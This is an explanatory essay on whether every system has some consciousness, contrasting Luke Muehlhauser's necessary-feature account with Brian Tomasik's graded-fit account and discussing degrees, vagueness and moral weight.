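# Does Every System Have Some Consciousness? Necessary-Feature and Graded-Fit Accounts

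## The disagreement and the terms it uses

The consciousness that concerns most philosophers of mind is subjective experience. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that being. Almost everyone agrees that adult humans are conscious, and most people think dogs are too. But people who agree about nearly everything else in the philosophy of mind can disagree about whether an electron has no consciousness or a tiny amount.

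The clearest statement of the dispute comes from a conversation on 6 October 2016 between Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Brian Tomasik, then research lead at the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with reducing suffering. Open Philanthropy was trying to work out which types of being deserve moral concern, since any such being might be a target for its grants. The two men discussed one plausible test, whether the being has subjective experience. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) is a set of notes rather than a transcript. It summarises Tomasik's main points, so Muehlhauser's side appears largely in reply. Muehlhauser (2017) gives his own position at much greater length in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, which came out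 of the same investigation and asks which beings are "moral patients", that is, beings whose interests matter for their own sake.

Muehlhauser thinks a system has no consciousness unless certain features are present and interact in the right way. Tomasik thinks features such as the ability to learn from reward, or to monitor one's own thinking, each add to a system's degree of consciousness, but that a system without any of them still has a little. In this report, "necessary-feature account" refers to Muehlhauser's view and "graded-fit account" to Tomasik's.

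"Fit" means how closely a system matches a concept. Tomasik pictures a space, called "thingspace", with one dimension for each property a thing can have, so that every thing is a point in it. A concept is a cluster of points, and the centre of the cluster, its centroid, is the concept's typical case. The nearer a system is to the centroid of "conscious", the better it fits. Since no point is infinitely far away, no system has a fit of exactly zero. As an illustration, the notes give a human a 99% fit and an electron a fit on the order of 0.01%.

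The answer matters to a grantmaker because it bears on moral weight, which is how much a being's interests count compared with those of others. Muehlhauser gives the example of a fixed sum of money that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. Choosing between them requires knowing whether trout count at all and, if they do, how much. His report addresses only whether a being counts. In the conversation the two questions are more closely connected, because the view that everything has some consciousness can easily become the view that everything has some moral weight.

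### What the two men share

Tomasik and Muehlhauser are both physicalists: they expect physical processes to explain consciousness completely. Type-A physicalists think that once we know the physical and functional facts, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Type-B physicalists agree that consciousness is physical, but think that someone could know every physical fact about a brain and still be unable to deduce what its experience is like. Tomasik endorses type A. In 2016 Muehlhauser wasn't certain that he did, but he placed himself much closer to type A than to type B. In his report he leans towards type A or similar views that may turn out to be equivalent to it.

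Muehlhauser and Tomasik are both type-A physicalists, so neither can suppose that an electron has some private experience that physics has missed. They could learn everything there is to know about electrons, agree on all of it, and still disagree about whether an electron has any consciousness, because they differ on how the concept of consciousness applies to those facts.

They also share functionalism, the view that what a system does, including its internal processing, decides whether it is conscious, whatever it is made of. Memory is similar in that both brains and some computer programs have it, though they are made of different materials. Internal processing matters because two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. Muehlhauser would not extend moral concern to a machine that reproduced a brain's outward behaviour by looking up each response in a giant table. In *How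 to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) describes functionalism as the idea that, for a system to be conscious, its parts need only stand in the right causal relations to one another and to its inputs and outputs. He shows how one can resist perhaps the strongest argument for this idea, and one of his two assumptions is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Muehlhauser and Tomasik accept both functionalism and vague boundaries, but these are therefore separate commitments, and holding one does not by itself justify holding the other.

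According to the notes, both men expect no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, just as there is none between software that counts as face recognition software and software that does not. In *Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik similarly compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Muehlhauser expects no clear line between individuals that have some experience and individuals that have none, or between the conscious and non-conscious mental processes within one individual. He is only moderately confident of this, and less confident than he is of physicalism or functionalism.

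Finally, both expect consciousness to take many forms and vary along many dimensions, and both suspect they would care more about some kinds of conscious system than others, depending on where each falls on those dimensions. Muehlhauser therefore accepts a good deal of gradation, but he denies that every system has at least some consciousness.

Muehlhauser's report assumes illusionism, which is not on the list of agreed points, and this affects how he writes. Strong illusionism holds that our experiences lack the special qualities they seem to have when we look inward, such as being intrinsic or beyond any functional description, and that science should explain why they seem to have them. He compares this to the blind spot. Vision seems continuous even though a patch of the retina has no receptors, and scientists have to explain why it seems that way. Muehlhauser still says that consciousness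 is real and that there is something it is like to be him; the illusion concerns what that something is. He is not sure that illusionism tells us much about which systems are conscious, and it does not obviously favour either answer about the electron.

Panpsychism, by contrast, is a direct answer. It is the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, including in the simplest physical things. The usual academic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes it, adds that mentality is fundamental. This version concerns experience rather than thought, so electrons might have some extremely basic kind of experience, but they need not have hopes. It also does not require a rock to have a mind, as long as the rock's fundamental parts do. The graded-fit account yields a different kind of panpsychism. It attributes some consciousness to the rock as well as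 to its particles, because both are points in thingspace, and as a type-A physicalist view it does not treat consciousness as fundamental.

### Defining consciousness by example

The phrase "something it is like" helps only a reader who already has the idea, and most stricter definitions assume some theory that one side or the other would reject. Muehlhauser therefore borrows a method from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, which is to point at cases. The technical term is "phenomenal consciousness", and it sets this sense apart from others such as being awake, or being aware of oneself. The positive examples are sensory experiences, imagery, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative ones are

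- the release of growth hormone,
- knowledge that one has but is not using at the moment,
- standing intentions, such as a plan to retire at sixty that one is not now thinking about,
- the reactions of the senses to a "masked" image, one that appears so briefly before another that the viewer does not report seeing it.

Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious thing, in everyday psychological terms, that all the positive examples have and all the negative ones lack.

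Muehlhauser adds an example from his youth. He would sometimes twist an ankle while playing basketball and not notice until play stopped, when he suddenly felt the pain. The pain is a positive example of phenomenal consciousness, and the earlier processing of the injury is, as far as he knows, a negative one. He adds the qualification because some part of his brain might have had an experience of the ankle that he couldn't access. He notes that negative examples in general are open to challenge. Most people would offer a rock as an obvious one, but panpsychists would reject it. He therefore softens his definition of phenomenal consciousness to what the uncontested positive examples have and the least contested negative examples plausibly lack.

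The softening is fairer to the graded-fit account, which would be false by definition if rocks and electrons were stipulated to be negative examples. The revision leaves the question open, though it is somewhat less precise. A child can learn the word "hot" from a stove and an ice cube, even though the ice cube still contains a good deal of heat. Similarly, a contrast between clear cases does not by itself show whether the negative examples have none of the feature or only a little. Schwitzgebel's wording, on which the negative examples lack the feature, suggests that they have none. A defender of the graded-fit account has to read "lack" loosely, as when someone says that a nearly empty fridge has nothing in it.

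### Vague, degreed and non-zero

Discussions of simple minds often fail to separate three questions: whether the concept of consciousness is vague, whether consciousness comes in degrees, and whether some things have none.

A concept is vague, or fuzzy, if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A property is degreed if a thing can have more or less of it. People confuse the two because they often occur together. Baldness, for example, is both vague and degreed, since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and one man can be balder than another. Mass is degreed without being vague. A brick has more mass than a feather, but nothing is a borderline case of having mass. Being on a mountain is vague but not degreed. A boulder near the foot may be neither clearly on the mountain nor clearly off it, but a boulder halfway up is not more on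 the mountain than one a little lower down.

Neither feature determines whether anything has exactly none. A property that comes in degrees can be absent from some things, as rest mass is absent from photons but not from electrons. Temperature measured from absolute zero also comes in degrees, but every body has some, because no body can be cooled all the way to zero.

| Property | Borderline cases? | Degrees? | Does anything have exactly none? |
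|---|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | No | Yes | Yes, a photon |
| Temperature above absolute zero | No | Yes | No body does |
| Baldness | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the ordinary view: a man with a full head of hair |
| Being on a mountain | Yes | No | Yes, a ship at sea |
| Consciousness, necessary-feature account | Yes | Its dimensions do; the account can leave open whether it does | Yes, an electron |
| Consciousness, graded-fit account | Yes, in everyday use | Yes | No |

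The necessary-feature account needs consciousness to have both borderline cases and clear cases of absence, and the two seem compatible. SelfAwarePatterns' *Borderline consciousness?* (2023), a blog post about Schwitzgebel's work on the subject, gives an example: perhaps humans, dogs and cats are determinately conscious, rocks and protons are determinately not, and a sea slug is neither. Someone who believes this accepts a fuzzy boundary but can still deny the panpsychist's claim that protons are conscious. Inferring that everything has some consciousness from the lack of a sharp line therefore requires a further premise.

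On the graded-fit account, the vagueness is in how much fit a system must have before speakers will call it conscious, just as everyone has some height but it is still unclear who is tall. If every system has some fit, there can be no borderline cases of having any fit at all.

### Degrees of consciousness and degrees of its features

The graded-fit account also assumes that consciousness comes in degrees, which some philosophers deny. Peter Carruthers, in The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), holds that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. He grants that a patient can be only just conscious as an anaesthetic takes effect, and that a shape at dusk can be only barely visible. But he argues that there is definitely something it is like to be half awake, so the degrees belong to wakefulness and perception, not phenomenal consciousness. William Lycan reaches a similar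 conclusion by distinguishing several kinds of consciousness. In IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* he argues that perceptual consciousness clearly has degrees, since some animals take in more information per second, draw more distinctions or have more senses than others. He treats awareness of one's own mental states as a separate kind. According to Conscious Entities' *Degrees of consciousness* (2019), he holds that phenomenal consciousness is the only kind that does not come in degrees.

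Such views draw on the determinacy objection, which holds that creatures can differ in what they experience, but that one creature cannot be more of a subject than another, because one cannot have "more of" a point of view. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, a review of the field, presents the objection in this form and counts it as rebutted. The objection looks weak as an argument against degrees once vagueness is distinguished from degree. Even if it is always determinate whether a creature is conscious, creatures could still differ in how conscious they are, just as objects differ in how much mass they have even though it is always determinate whether an object has mass.

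The sceptics are nevertheless right that a graded feature of experience need not be a degree of consciousness. One toothache is stronger than another, one animal's sight is sharper than another's, and a person at a concert has more going on in their experience than a person in a dark room. These differences need not make anyone more conscious, just as extra pages don't make a long novel more of a novel than a short one. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, asks what it would take for a degreed property to count as degrees of consciousness, and applies his analysis to various theories. He argues that the most prominent objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He thinks that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, but that most theories imply that it does.

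Andrew Y. Lee's *The Light & the Room* examines the metaphor that the lights are on inside a conscious being. "Consciousness" can then mean the light, which is whatever makes the being feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what it feels like to be that being. Carruthers can accept that rooms differ endlessly in what they contain and still hold that the light is either on or off, whereas someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees in the strict sense has to say that the light itself can be dimmer or brighter.

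In the newest contribution, *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the adjective "conscious" sometimes works like "bent" or "damp", which apply to anything with more than zero of the relevant property. A rod with the slightest bend is bent, though another rod can be more bent. This would explain why both camps sound right, since such a word distinguishes some from none and also allows comparison. It also affects how to state Tomasik's conclusion. If "conscious" works like "bent", an electron with any amount of consciousness is conscious, but if it works like "tall", the electron may have a little of the relevant quantity without counting as conscious, as a toddler has height without being tall.

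None of this settles whether an electron is conscious. Lee concludes that on most theories some creatures are more conscious than others. Tomasik's view requires such degrees, but Muehlhauser can accept them too, because a property that comes in degrees can still be absent altogether. Rest mass comes in degrees, for example, and a photon has none.

### Degree and probability

A low number for a system's consciousness can mean that the system has only a little consciousness, or that someone doubts whether it has any. Tomasik's 0.01% for the electron is meant in the first sense, as a measure of fit. It does not mean that one electron in ten thousand is conscious, or that there is a small chance that all of them are. Muehlhauser's conclusions about animals concern how likely they are to be conscious at all. He thinks mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and insects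 are unlikely to be, and he describes the underlying probabilities as "made-up" and hard to justify.

Tomasik suggests that the ratio of an insect's neuron count to a human's, or the ratio of the square roots of those counts, may be one rough guide to their relative degree of consciousness. A neuron count does not answer the question for Muehlhauser, who would need to know what the insect's brain does before he could tell whether his concern extends to it. Suppose two people each give a honeybee 10%, one meaning that it has a tenth of a human's degree of consciousness and the other that there is a one-in-ten chance it is conscious at all. A complete theory of the bee's brain might move the second person's figure to 0% or nearly 100%, but could leave the first person's unchanged. If both multiply their figure by the bee's interests to decide how much to spend on bees, they may arrive at the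 same budget, which is probably one reason people so easily confuse the two kinds of number.

The probabilities are hard to interpret for anyone who accepts fuzzy boundaries, as both men do. If a case is truly borderline, there is no hidden fact for evidence to reveal, so it is unclear what a probability would be a probability of. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that wondering whether it is "probable" that all mammals are conscious begins to look like wondering whether any birds are wise. Muehlhauser admits that fuzziness makes his question difficult even to formulate, and he reluctantly keeps using the word "conscious" until science can replace it with a more detailed set of capacities. But the difficulty arises only in borderline cases, and he does not count an electron as one. He thinks its consciousness is zero in the same plain sense that a photon's rest mass is zero.

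## The view that every system fits the concept of consciousness to some degree

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) proposes that consciousness belongs to computation in general, and that different computations have different kinds of consciousness, some too alien for us to imagine. He uses "computation" to mean any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions, whether or not a computer could carry it out. Every physical process is a computation in this sense, including the fall of a stone and the activity of a brain.

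Calling everything a computation does not yet show that everything is conscious. For that he relies mainly on an argument about concepts.

### The argument from thingspace

The argument has four steps.

1. Consciousness is a concept that we use to classify physical systems. It is not a further thing that a system contains in addition to its physical activity.
2. A concept is a cluster in thingspace, with a centroid.
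3. Every system is a point in thingspace, and no point is infinitely far from the centroid of "conscious".
4. A system's fit with a concept is the inverse of its distance from the centroid, so a finite distance gives a fit above zero.

The first step follows from type-A physicalism. Once we know how all the particles in a computer move, the only remaining question is whether we want the word "conscious" to cover that sort of movement. Tomasik defends the second step in *Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, on the website Reducing Suffering. We can define "electron" by pointing at one, because all electrons are physically identical. Pointing at our own experience doesn't define "conscious" in the same way, because every other mind differs at least slightly from our own. We have to decide which similarities matter, and this gives us a cluster.

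The argument also applies to concepts other than consciousness. Tomasik accepts that an atom has a tiny "degree of tableness", since atoms and tables both have mass and both recoil when something hits them. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he would also say that an electron fits the concept of life to some tiny degree. Muehlhauser rejects the fourth step because he doesn't think something falls under a concept, even slightly, just because it is a finite distance from that concept.

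Tomasik allows one possible exception, for concepts that match strict divisions in fundamental physics, such as between matter and antimatter. An electron has the same mass as its antimatter counterpart, the positron, but this doesn't make the electron slightly antimatter. Consciousness could be a second exception if dualism were true and the mind were something over and above the physical, because simple physical systems might then lack it completely. Tomasik points out that mainly dualists can avoid his conclusion this way, and Muehlhauser is not a dualist.

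Tomasik also grants, on Reducing Suffering, that anyone who prefers to can draw a definite boundary around a cluster, provided they accept that its exact position is arbitrary. A physicalist can therefore leave electrons outside the boundary without making any mistake about physics. Tomasik prefers not to draw one. He replies to critics who think he stretches the concept too far that what one person considers wise caution, another considers parochial. He is even willing to call his view "concept creep", in which people widen a concept because they have become more sensitive to harm.

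### How much fit a system has

The percentages in Open Philanthropy's notes, 99% for a human and about 0.01% for an electron, only illustrate the idea. The notes also give the human a 1% fit with "non-conscious" and a turtle a 0.1% fit with "mammal". None of these figures comes from measurement, and Tomasik has no numerical estimate of an electron's moral weight.

The notes don't explain how to turn distances into percentages, but the pair of figures for the human suggests one way. Let *c* be a system's distance from the centroid of "conscious" and *n* its distance from the centroid of "non-conscious". If the two fits are inversely proportional to these distances and add up to 100%, the fit with "conscious" is *n*/(*c* + *n*). A human at 99% is then 99 times as far from the "non-conscious" centroid as from the "conscious" one, and an electron at 0.01% is 9,999 times as far from the "conscious"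 centroid as from the "non-conscious" one. But a system at the "non-conscious" centroid would have a fit of zero on this formula, so whether every system fits the concept to some degree depends partly on the formula.

A system gets closer to the "conscious" centroid by having more of the relevant features, such as learning from reward (reinforcement learning) or monitoring its own thinking (meta-cognition). Each adds a different amount and neither is required. For pain, Tomasik gives a longer list, which includes

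- classifying a stimulus as bad and recoiling from it,
- learning to avoid it,
- attending to its source,
- forming unpleasant memories of it,
- trying to escape, even at the cost of other things one values.

On this view, a system that does some of the things that make up pain has some degree of pain. In Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness is a process not a moment*, Tomasik imagines a program with a variable called "pain_level" that prints a complaint every second until the variable drops below 5. He attributes an extremely tiny degree of pain to the program. Setting the variable to an enormous number would not create enormous pain, because the program would still do nothing except complain. He thinks the degree depends on how rich and varied a system's responses are, including its internal ones. He therefore thinks that even a giant lookup table that behaves like a human has some consciousness,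 though of a shallower kind than a human's.

Going through features one by one would take a long time, so Open Philanthropy's notes also suggest some rough shortcuts. For a program, they propose comparing its lines of code, or the number of steps it takes, with what a brain-like general artificial intelligence would need. Qualitative changes in what the program does would also matter. For an animal, they propose using the number of neurons or its square root. A human has about 85 billion neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000. The fly would be about 1/850,000 as conscious as a human by neuron count, but about 1/920 as conscious by the square root. The choice between these two equally rough measures changes the answer by a factor of more than 900.

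These shortcuts also measure something different from fit. Fit is highest at the typical case and falls off in every direction, whereas a neuron count can keep rising. Tomasik expects that we would consider minds more advanced than ours to be even more conscious than humans. This makes more sense if consciousness is an amount of certain abilities than if it is closeness to a typical case, unless the typical case is itself more advanced than a human. The difference matters for the electron, which has no neurons and so scores above zero only on fit.

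### What we don't know about ourselves

Two of Tomasik's other arguments start from how little we understand our own consciousness. He writes that when people tell him insects obviously aren't conscious because they only react automatically, he asks whether they would have predicted their own consciousness if they didn't already know about it from the inside. He then asks what their brains have that an insect's lacks. When they can't answer, he asks how they can be so sure about the insect.

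They probably shouldn't be so sure, but someone who doesn't know what makes her conscious can't be sure that the insect is conscious either. The argument gives her a reason to raise her probability that the insect has experiences, but not to think that it has a small degree of experience, let alone that everything does. Muehlhauser can accept the argument, since he too thinks he would need to understand an insect's brain better before deciding. The argument is also weaker for simpler systems, just as someone who doesn't know how a radio works, and so can't tell which of its parts are essential, can still be confident that a brick isn't receiving a broadcast.

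In the second argument, Tomasik imagines describing a human brain to a stranger in complete physical detail, without using words such as "feeling" or "awareness". He thinks the stranger would probably conclude that the thing was an unconscious machine. The stranger would be wrong, so our usual way of judging consciousness must be badly flawed. Tomasik wants a conception of consciousness on which the brain he described would obviously be conscious.

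This casts doubt on our intuition that simple systems have no experience, since by the same intuition we wouldn't count as conscious either. But showing that a test misses some conscious systems doesn't show that every system it rejects is conscious. Someone who saw only a list of the electrical states inside a computer might not realise that it was playing chess, but it wouldn't follow that a toaster plays chess to some degree. Theories that require particular features can also meet Tomasik's demand. If consciousness consists in a certain kind of processing, anyone who knows this and finds that processing in the description will conclude that the brain is conscious, without having to say the same about a rock.

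### Local and global broadcasting

Global workspace theory does name a kind of processing. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and many other functions to use it. Tomasik objects that the difference between local and global broadcasting is fuzzy, and he expects any other proposed cut-off to be fuzzy too.

He develops this point on Reducing Suffering with a 24-step story about someone who treads on a tack. Nerves in the foot fire, the signal travels to the brain, the brain assesses the damage, and the assessment spreads across the brain at step 14. At step 15 the person realises that their foot hurts, and at step 17 they cry out. According to global workspace theory, conscious pain starts at step 14. It might start at step 15 on theories that consciousness consists of thoughts about one's own experiences, and someone who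 thinks speech is essential would choose step 17.

Tomasik asks why the broadcast at step 14 has to reach the whole brain. A group of neurons might cause substantial changes in its own area without affecting anything further away. A spinal reflex carries information and triggers a response without involving the brain. Even a single neuron combines signals for and against firing, and affects downstream neurons when it fires. He asks why these systems shouldn't be marginally conscious too.

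Tomasik's examples make it hard to say exactly how widely a brain must broadcast something for it to be conscious. But they stop at the single neuron, which still receives signals and passes on a result. An electron has no parts that could broadcast anything to one another. To count it as conscious to some degree, he has to return to his very broad definition of computation or to the argument from thingspace.

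He also suggests that the moral importance of the steps might follow a smooth curve, highest around steps 14 and 15. If the curve never quite reaches zero, he says, we should care at least a tiny bit about the nerve signals in the foot. Tomasik sees no fundamental discontinuities in physics and infers that there should be none in how much we value different systems, though our concern might fall very steeply as systems become simpler. But a smooth decline can end at zero, as when a car slows smoothly to a stop, so the lack of discontinuities doesn't settle the disputed question of whether the curve reaches zero.

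### From human brains to computation in general

Tomasik also argues that consciousness can't depend on details of the human brain, such as how the thalamus connects to the cortex. If two mechanisms do the same job, he sees no reason why it should matter which one a system has. Theories that neuroscientists base on human brains also give us little guidance about very different minds. He concludes that consciousness must concern computation itself, in which case it will be widespread.

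Functionalists agree that the material and the exact wiring don't matter. But many views lie between requiring one particular brain structure and accepting computation of any kind. Consciousness might require a particular kind of computation that brains, computers and perhaps alien organisms could all perform, as in Muehlhauser's functionalism.

Tomasik himself considers whether Turing-completeness might provide a cut-off that isn't arbitrary. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it could compute anything that is computable. He is sceptical because he doesn't see why subjective experience should depend so closely on a technical idea from computer science. His doubt is fair, but other requirements might be more closely connected with experience.

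### The comparison with life

Tomasik thinks the concept of life is as complicated and fuzzy as the concept of consciousness. Viruses have genes and evolve by natural selection, but they have no cells or metabolism of their own and can't reproduce naturally without a host. Biologists have agreed on a list of properties that define life, but he thinks they could reasonably have chosen a different one. A similar convention for consciousness might require neurons, which would exclude sponges and all computer minds. He considers that convention just as arbitrary.

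He then argues that even rocks have some of the properties of life. They have an organised structure, they absorb and release energy, and they move when wind or water pushes them. They can even "reproduce" by splitting into smaller rocks. He says that if he valued life for its own sake, he would probably be a hylozoist, someone who thinks all matter is in some sense alive.

Viruses show that life has borderline cases, but a biologist can accept this and still insist that a rock has no life at all. Tomasik's stronger conclusion, that everything fits the concept to some degree, depends on the example of rocks, which resemble living things only slightly. When a bacterium divides, each half grows and can divide again, whereas a rock that keeps splitting ends up as sand. We could call the splitting a trace of reproduction, or say that it isn't reproduction but resembles it in one respect. The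 comparison with life gives us no reason to prefer either description.

Tomasik makes a related comparison with *élan vital*, the force once thought to make things alive, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014). He says that today we could identify *élan vital* with the set of properties that define life, drop the idea as too imprecise, or say that everything has a trace of it. He thinks these options differ only in their words and imagery, and that the same is true of the corresponding views of consciousness. If so, the comparison gives us no reason to choose the third option over the other two.

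### Dennett's "sort of"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Tomasik often cites, also rejected the idea that consciousness is either fully present or fully absent. In a 2017 discussion that Tomasik quotes, Dennett said that consciousness comes in many degrees and varieties, and he called it "a really preposterous mistake" to think that a single property divides conscious things from the rest. He described the brain as a collection of subsystems that "sort of" know, decide and feel, and that together amount to real knowing, deciding and feeling. In his view, animals have fewer layers of such subsystems than humans and lack language, so by human standards they are "sort of" conscious.

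Dennett's view is about creatures that have at least some of the layers, and an electron has none. Denying that a single property divides conscious things from the rest doesn't commit him to saying that everything is slightly conscious. Similarly, there may be no single property that all games share and everything else lacks, but most people would still say that a puddle isn't a game to any degree. Tomasik would disagree about the puddle, but only because he already accepts the argument from thingspace.

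Dennett also wrote that the capacity to suffer depends on the capacity for wide-ranging and finely discriminating desires, expectations and other sophisticated mental states. This view allows for many degrees of suffering among animals, but it gives no reason to think that a particle with no desires or expectations suffers at all.

Both sides quote the same passage from Dennett, which compares asking which mammals are conscious with asking which birds are wise. Muehlhauser quotes it to illustrate an unwelcome consequence of assuming that consciousness has a fuzzy boundary. Tomasik uses it, in the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, to argue that we should stop sorting things into conscious and unconscious. Dennett is arguing against a sharp line between the two, which neither Muehlhauser nor Tomasik believes in.

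### Consciousness as an ethical choice

If the physical facts don't determine how widely to apply the concept, Tomasik thinks we should decide based on our ethical feelings. He discusses an objection by Augustine Lee that consciousness might need complicated brain structures and be absent from simple physics, just as a car can drive but its steering wheel doesn't have a little "drive"-ness of its own. Tomasik calls this a valid point and says it may be a reason to attribute less consciousness to fundamental physics.

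But he maintains that how much consciousness we attribute to a system is always up to us. He thinks that on the most helpful definition, a process is conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. By the same reasoning, if driving mattered morally, we would first decide how much a steering wheel mattered by itself and then say that it had that much driving.

Some questions about consciousness are still factual on this view. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares "consciousness" with "justice". People disagree about what justice is, but once they agree on a definition, how just a particular society is becomes a factual question. Similarly, whether a fly's brain monitors its own emotional signals is a factual question, but whether we should define conscious suffering in terms of that kind of monitoring is partly a moral one.

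Muehlhauser wants to find out how the things we now loosely call "consciousness" work before deciding which of them matter morally. He refuses to define consciousness as the mental processes he morally cares about, because he thinks this makes scientific explanation and moral judgement hard to separate. He compares himself to the early microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who studied tiny organisms without first trying to settle what people meant by "life".

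Like Tomasik, Muehlhauser doesn't think he is looking for objective moral facts. He wants to know what he would value if he were better informed. But he separates the question of whether a being is conscious from the question of whether he cares about it. He says he might have no moral concern for a being whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant, and he would still call it conscious. On Tomasik's definition, someone who had no concern for this being would have to say that it had no consciousness.

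The definition also fits badly with the argument from thingspace, which is supposed to show that no system has exactly zero consciousness. If moral concern determines how conscious something is, a person who has no concern for electrons can correctly say that electrons have no consciousness. Tomasik seems willing to allow this. In the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says that we might legitimately decide that only really complex systems, such as animal brains, matter morally. On the Reducing Suffering website, he says he may well give no value to a short program that stores its level of pleasure as "infinity".

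Perhaps he means that our values determine which dimensions of thingspace matter and how much, and that distance from the centroid then determines the degree of consciousness. Someone who cared a lot about self-monitoring would put electrons very far from the centroid, but still at a finite distance. This would make the two ideas consistent. But if we are free to decide how to measure the distance, it is hard to see why we aren't also free to decide that systems beyond a certain distance have no consciousness at all.

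## The view that some features are required for any consciousness

Muehlhauser holds that a system has no consciousness at all unless it has certain features that interact in the right way. Open Philanthropy's notes apply the same requirement to moral weight, on the assumption that only conscious beings matter morally.

The account implies that some systems have no consciousness, but it leaves open how demanding the requirement is. If consciousness requires an elaborate model of oneself, perhaps even chimpanzees lack it, but crabs may have it if some fairly simple processing is enough.

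### Why some processing might not count

The main evidence that consciousness requires special features comes from humans. As far as we know, most of what a human brain does involves no experience, including some quite sophisticated work. Muehlhauser infers that consciousness results from particular kinds of information processing rather than from information processing in general.

Blindsight is a well-known example. Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when they have to guess, they can often tell whether an X or an O is there, or whether something is moving. Muehlhauser also describes an experiment by Hu and Goodale in which people with normal sight briefly saw a virtual block beside another that was 10% wider or narrower. When they showed the block's size with finger and thumb, they judged the same block to be smaller beside a larger one.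 When they reached out to grasp it, they opened their hand by the same amount whichever neighbour they had seen. This suggests that the brain guides the hand with visual information that differs from what the person consciously sees. Muehlhauser thinks this explanation could well be right, but could also well be quite mistaken.

These examples depend on what people can report, but a person's brain might also have "hidden qualia", experiences that the person can't introspect or talk about. Tomasik similarly suggests that during dreamless sleep, parts of the brain might be conscious in some alien way even though the person isn't. Muehlhauser considers hidden qualia a coherent possibility, and he slightly raised his probabilities that various animals are conscious after looking into the arguments for hidden qualia in January 2017. But hidden qualia would only make the requirements for consciousness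 less strict. The part of the brain that guides a grasping hand is still a complicated system, so finding experience there would be little evidence that an electron is conscious.

### Why he expects a fuzzy boundary

Muehlhauser explains his view of the boundary with a story about two groups before modern science, one that holds water sacred and one that holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H2O, the water-lovers can carry on much as before, apart from some debate about oddities such as heavy water. The life-lovers have more trouble, because biologists explain life by many processes, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, which vary between organisms. If they value every carbon-based thing that grows and reproduces, they have to include certain crystals. If they insist that a living thing must reproduce without help, they exclude the cuckoo yellowjacket wasp.

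Muehlhauser expects consciousness to turn out like life. He admits he has no conclusive argument, but he finds it unlikely that a single mutation separated creatures with some experience from ancestors with none, or that a fetus or infant becomes conscious at one precise moment. He also quotes Dennett's discussion of the philosopher David Sanford's mock proof that mammals don't exist: every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there were any mammals there would have to be infinitely many, but there have been only finitely many. Dennett replies that mammals developed gradually from earlier animals called therapsids, and that we should stop looking for a first mammal. This gradual development gives us no reason to say that the bacteria from which mammals descend were slightly mammalian, although the graded-fit account implies that they were.

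He finds weaker support in a rare condition called auto-activation deficit, in which patients can do many things when prompted but start almost nothing on their own. After a stroke, one 61-year-old clerk could play cards and answer questions, but only while someone kept prompting him. A 35-year-old woman fell silent during a car journey and for some time said nothing of her own accord, though she could understand and repeat sentences. A month later she said that her mind had been "empty" and nothing had mattered. Patients can therefore lose one part of the mind while keeping another that seems inseparable from it. In severe cases they may be close to a vegetative state, with no obvious point at which experience ends.

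The woman seems to have followed what the doctors were saying even while she had no wish to reply. If she was conscious then, consciousness doesn't require much motivation or spontaneous thought.

### Whether the zero is exact

A concept can have a fuzzy boundary and still clearly not apply to some things. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Muehlhauser denies that an electron is furniture to even a tiny degree, although nobody has a sharp definition of furniture. He thinks a concept's fuzzy border fades as we move away from it, until we can't tell it from zero.

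Muehlhauser could mean that an electron has no consciousness, or that it has a negligible amount, which he rounds down to zero. On the second reading, an electron's consciousness is like the weight of a feather on a lorry weighbridge, which is too small to measure but still above zero. The notes leave room for this reading, because they say that the border becomes indistinguishable from zero "at least, for the purposes of moral caring".

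Other passages in the notes suggest that the zero is exact. According to the notes, a system needs the right features to have "non-zero consciousness", which implies that a system without them has none. The notes also contrast Muehlhauser's model with Tomasik's: where Muehlhauser's gives a system zero moral weight, Tomasik's might give it a weight so low that we could treat it as zero in practice. This contrast would have little point if Muehlhauser were also rounding. The notes therefore support an exact zero fairly well for moral weight and somewhat less well for consciousness. The comparison between an electron's consciousness and a photon's rest mass is accurate only if the zero is exact.

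In *Hi, I'm Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy's new report on consciousness*, a reader of an online forum asked Muehlhauser (2017) whether he assigned a 0% probability to electrons being conscious. He didn't give a number. He said the question raised the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to outweigh everything else, and that the possibility of electron consciousness did not currently affect what he did. His answer is compatible with the view that electrons have no consciousness at all, since someone can hold that view and still allow a small chance of being wrong.

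### Interacting in the right way

Muehlhauser cares how a system's features interact, and the giant look-up table helps explain why. The table behaves like a human brain, and in the version in Open Philanthropy's notes it takes far more computational steps than the brain does, yet he has no concern for it. Neither the right behaviour nor a large amount of computation is enough for him, because he cares about what the steps do. Tomasik suggests the number of steps as one rough measure for programs, but by that measure alone the table would be more conscious than the brain.

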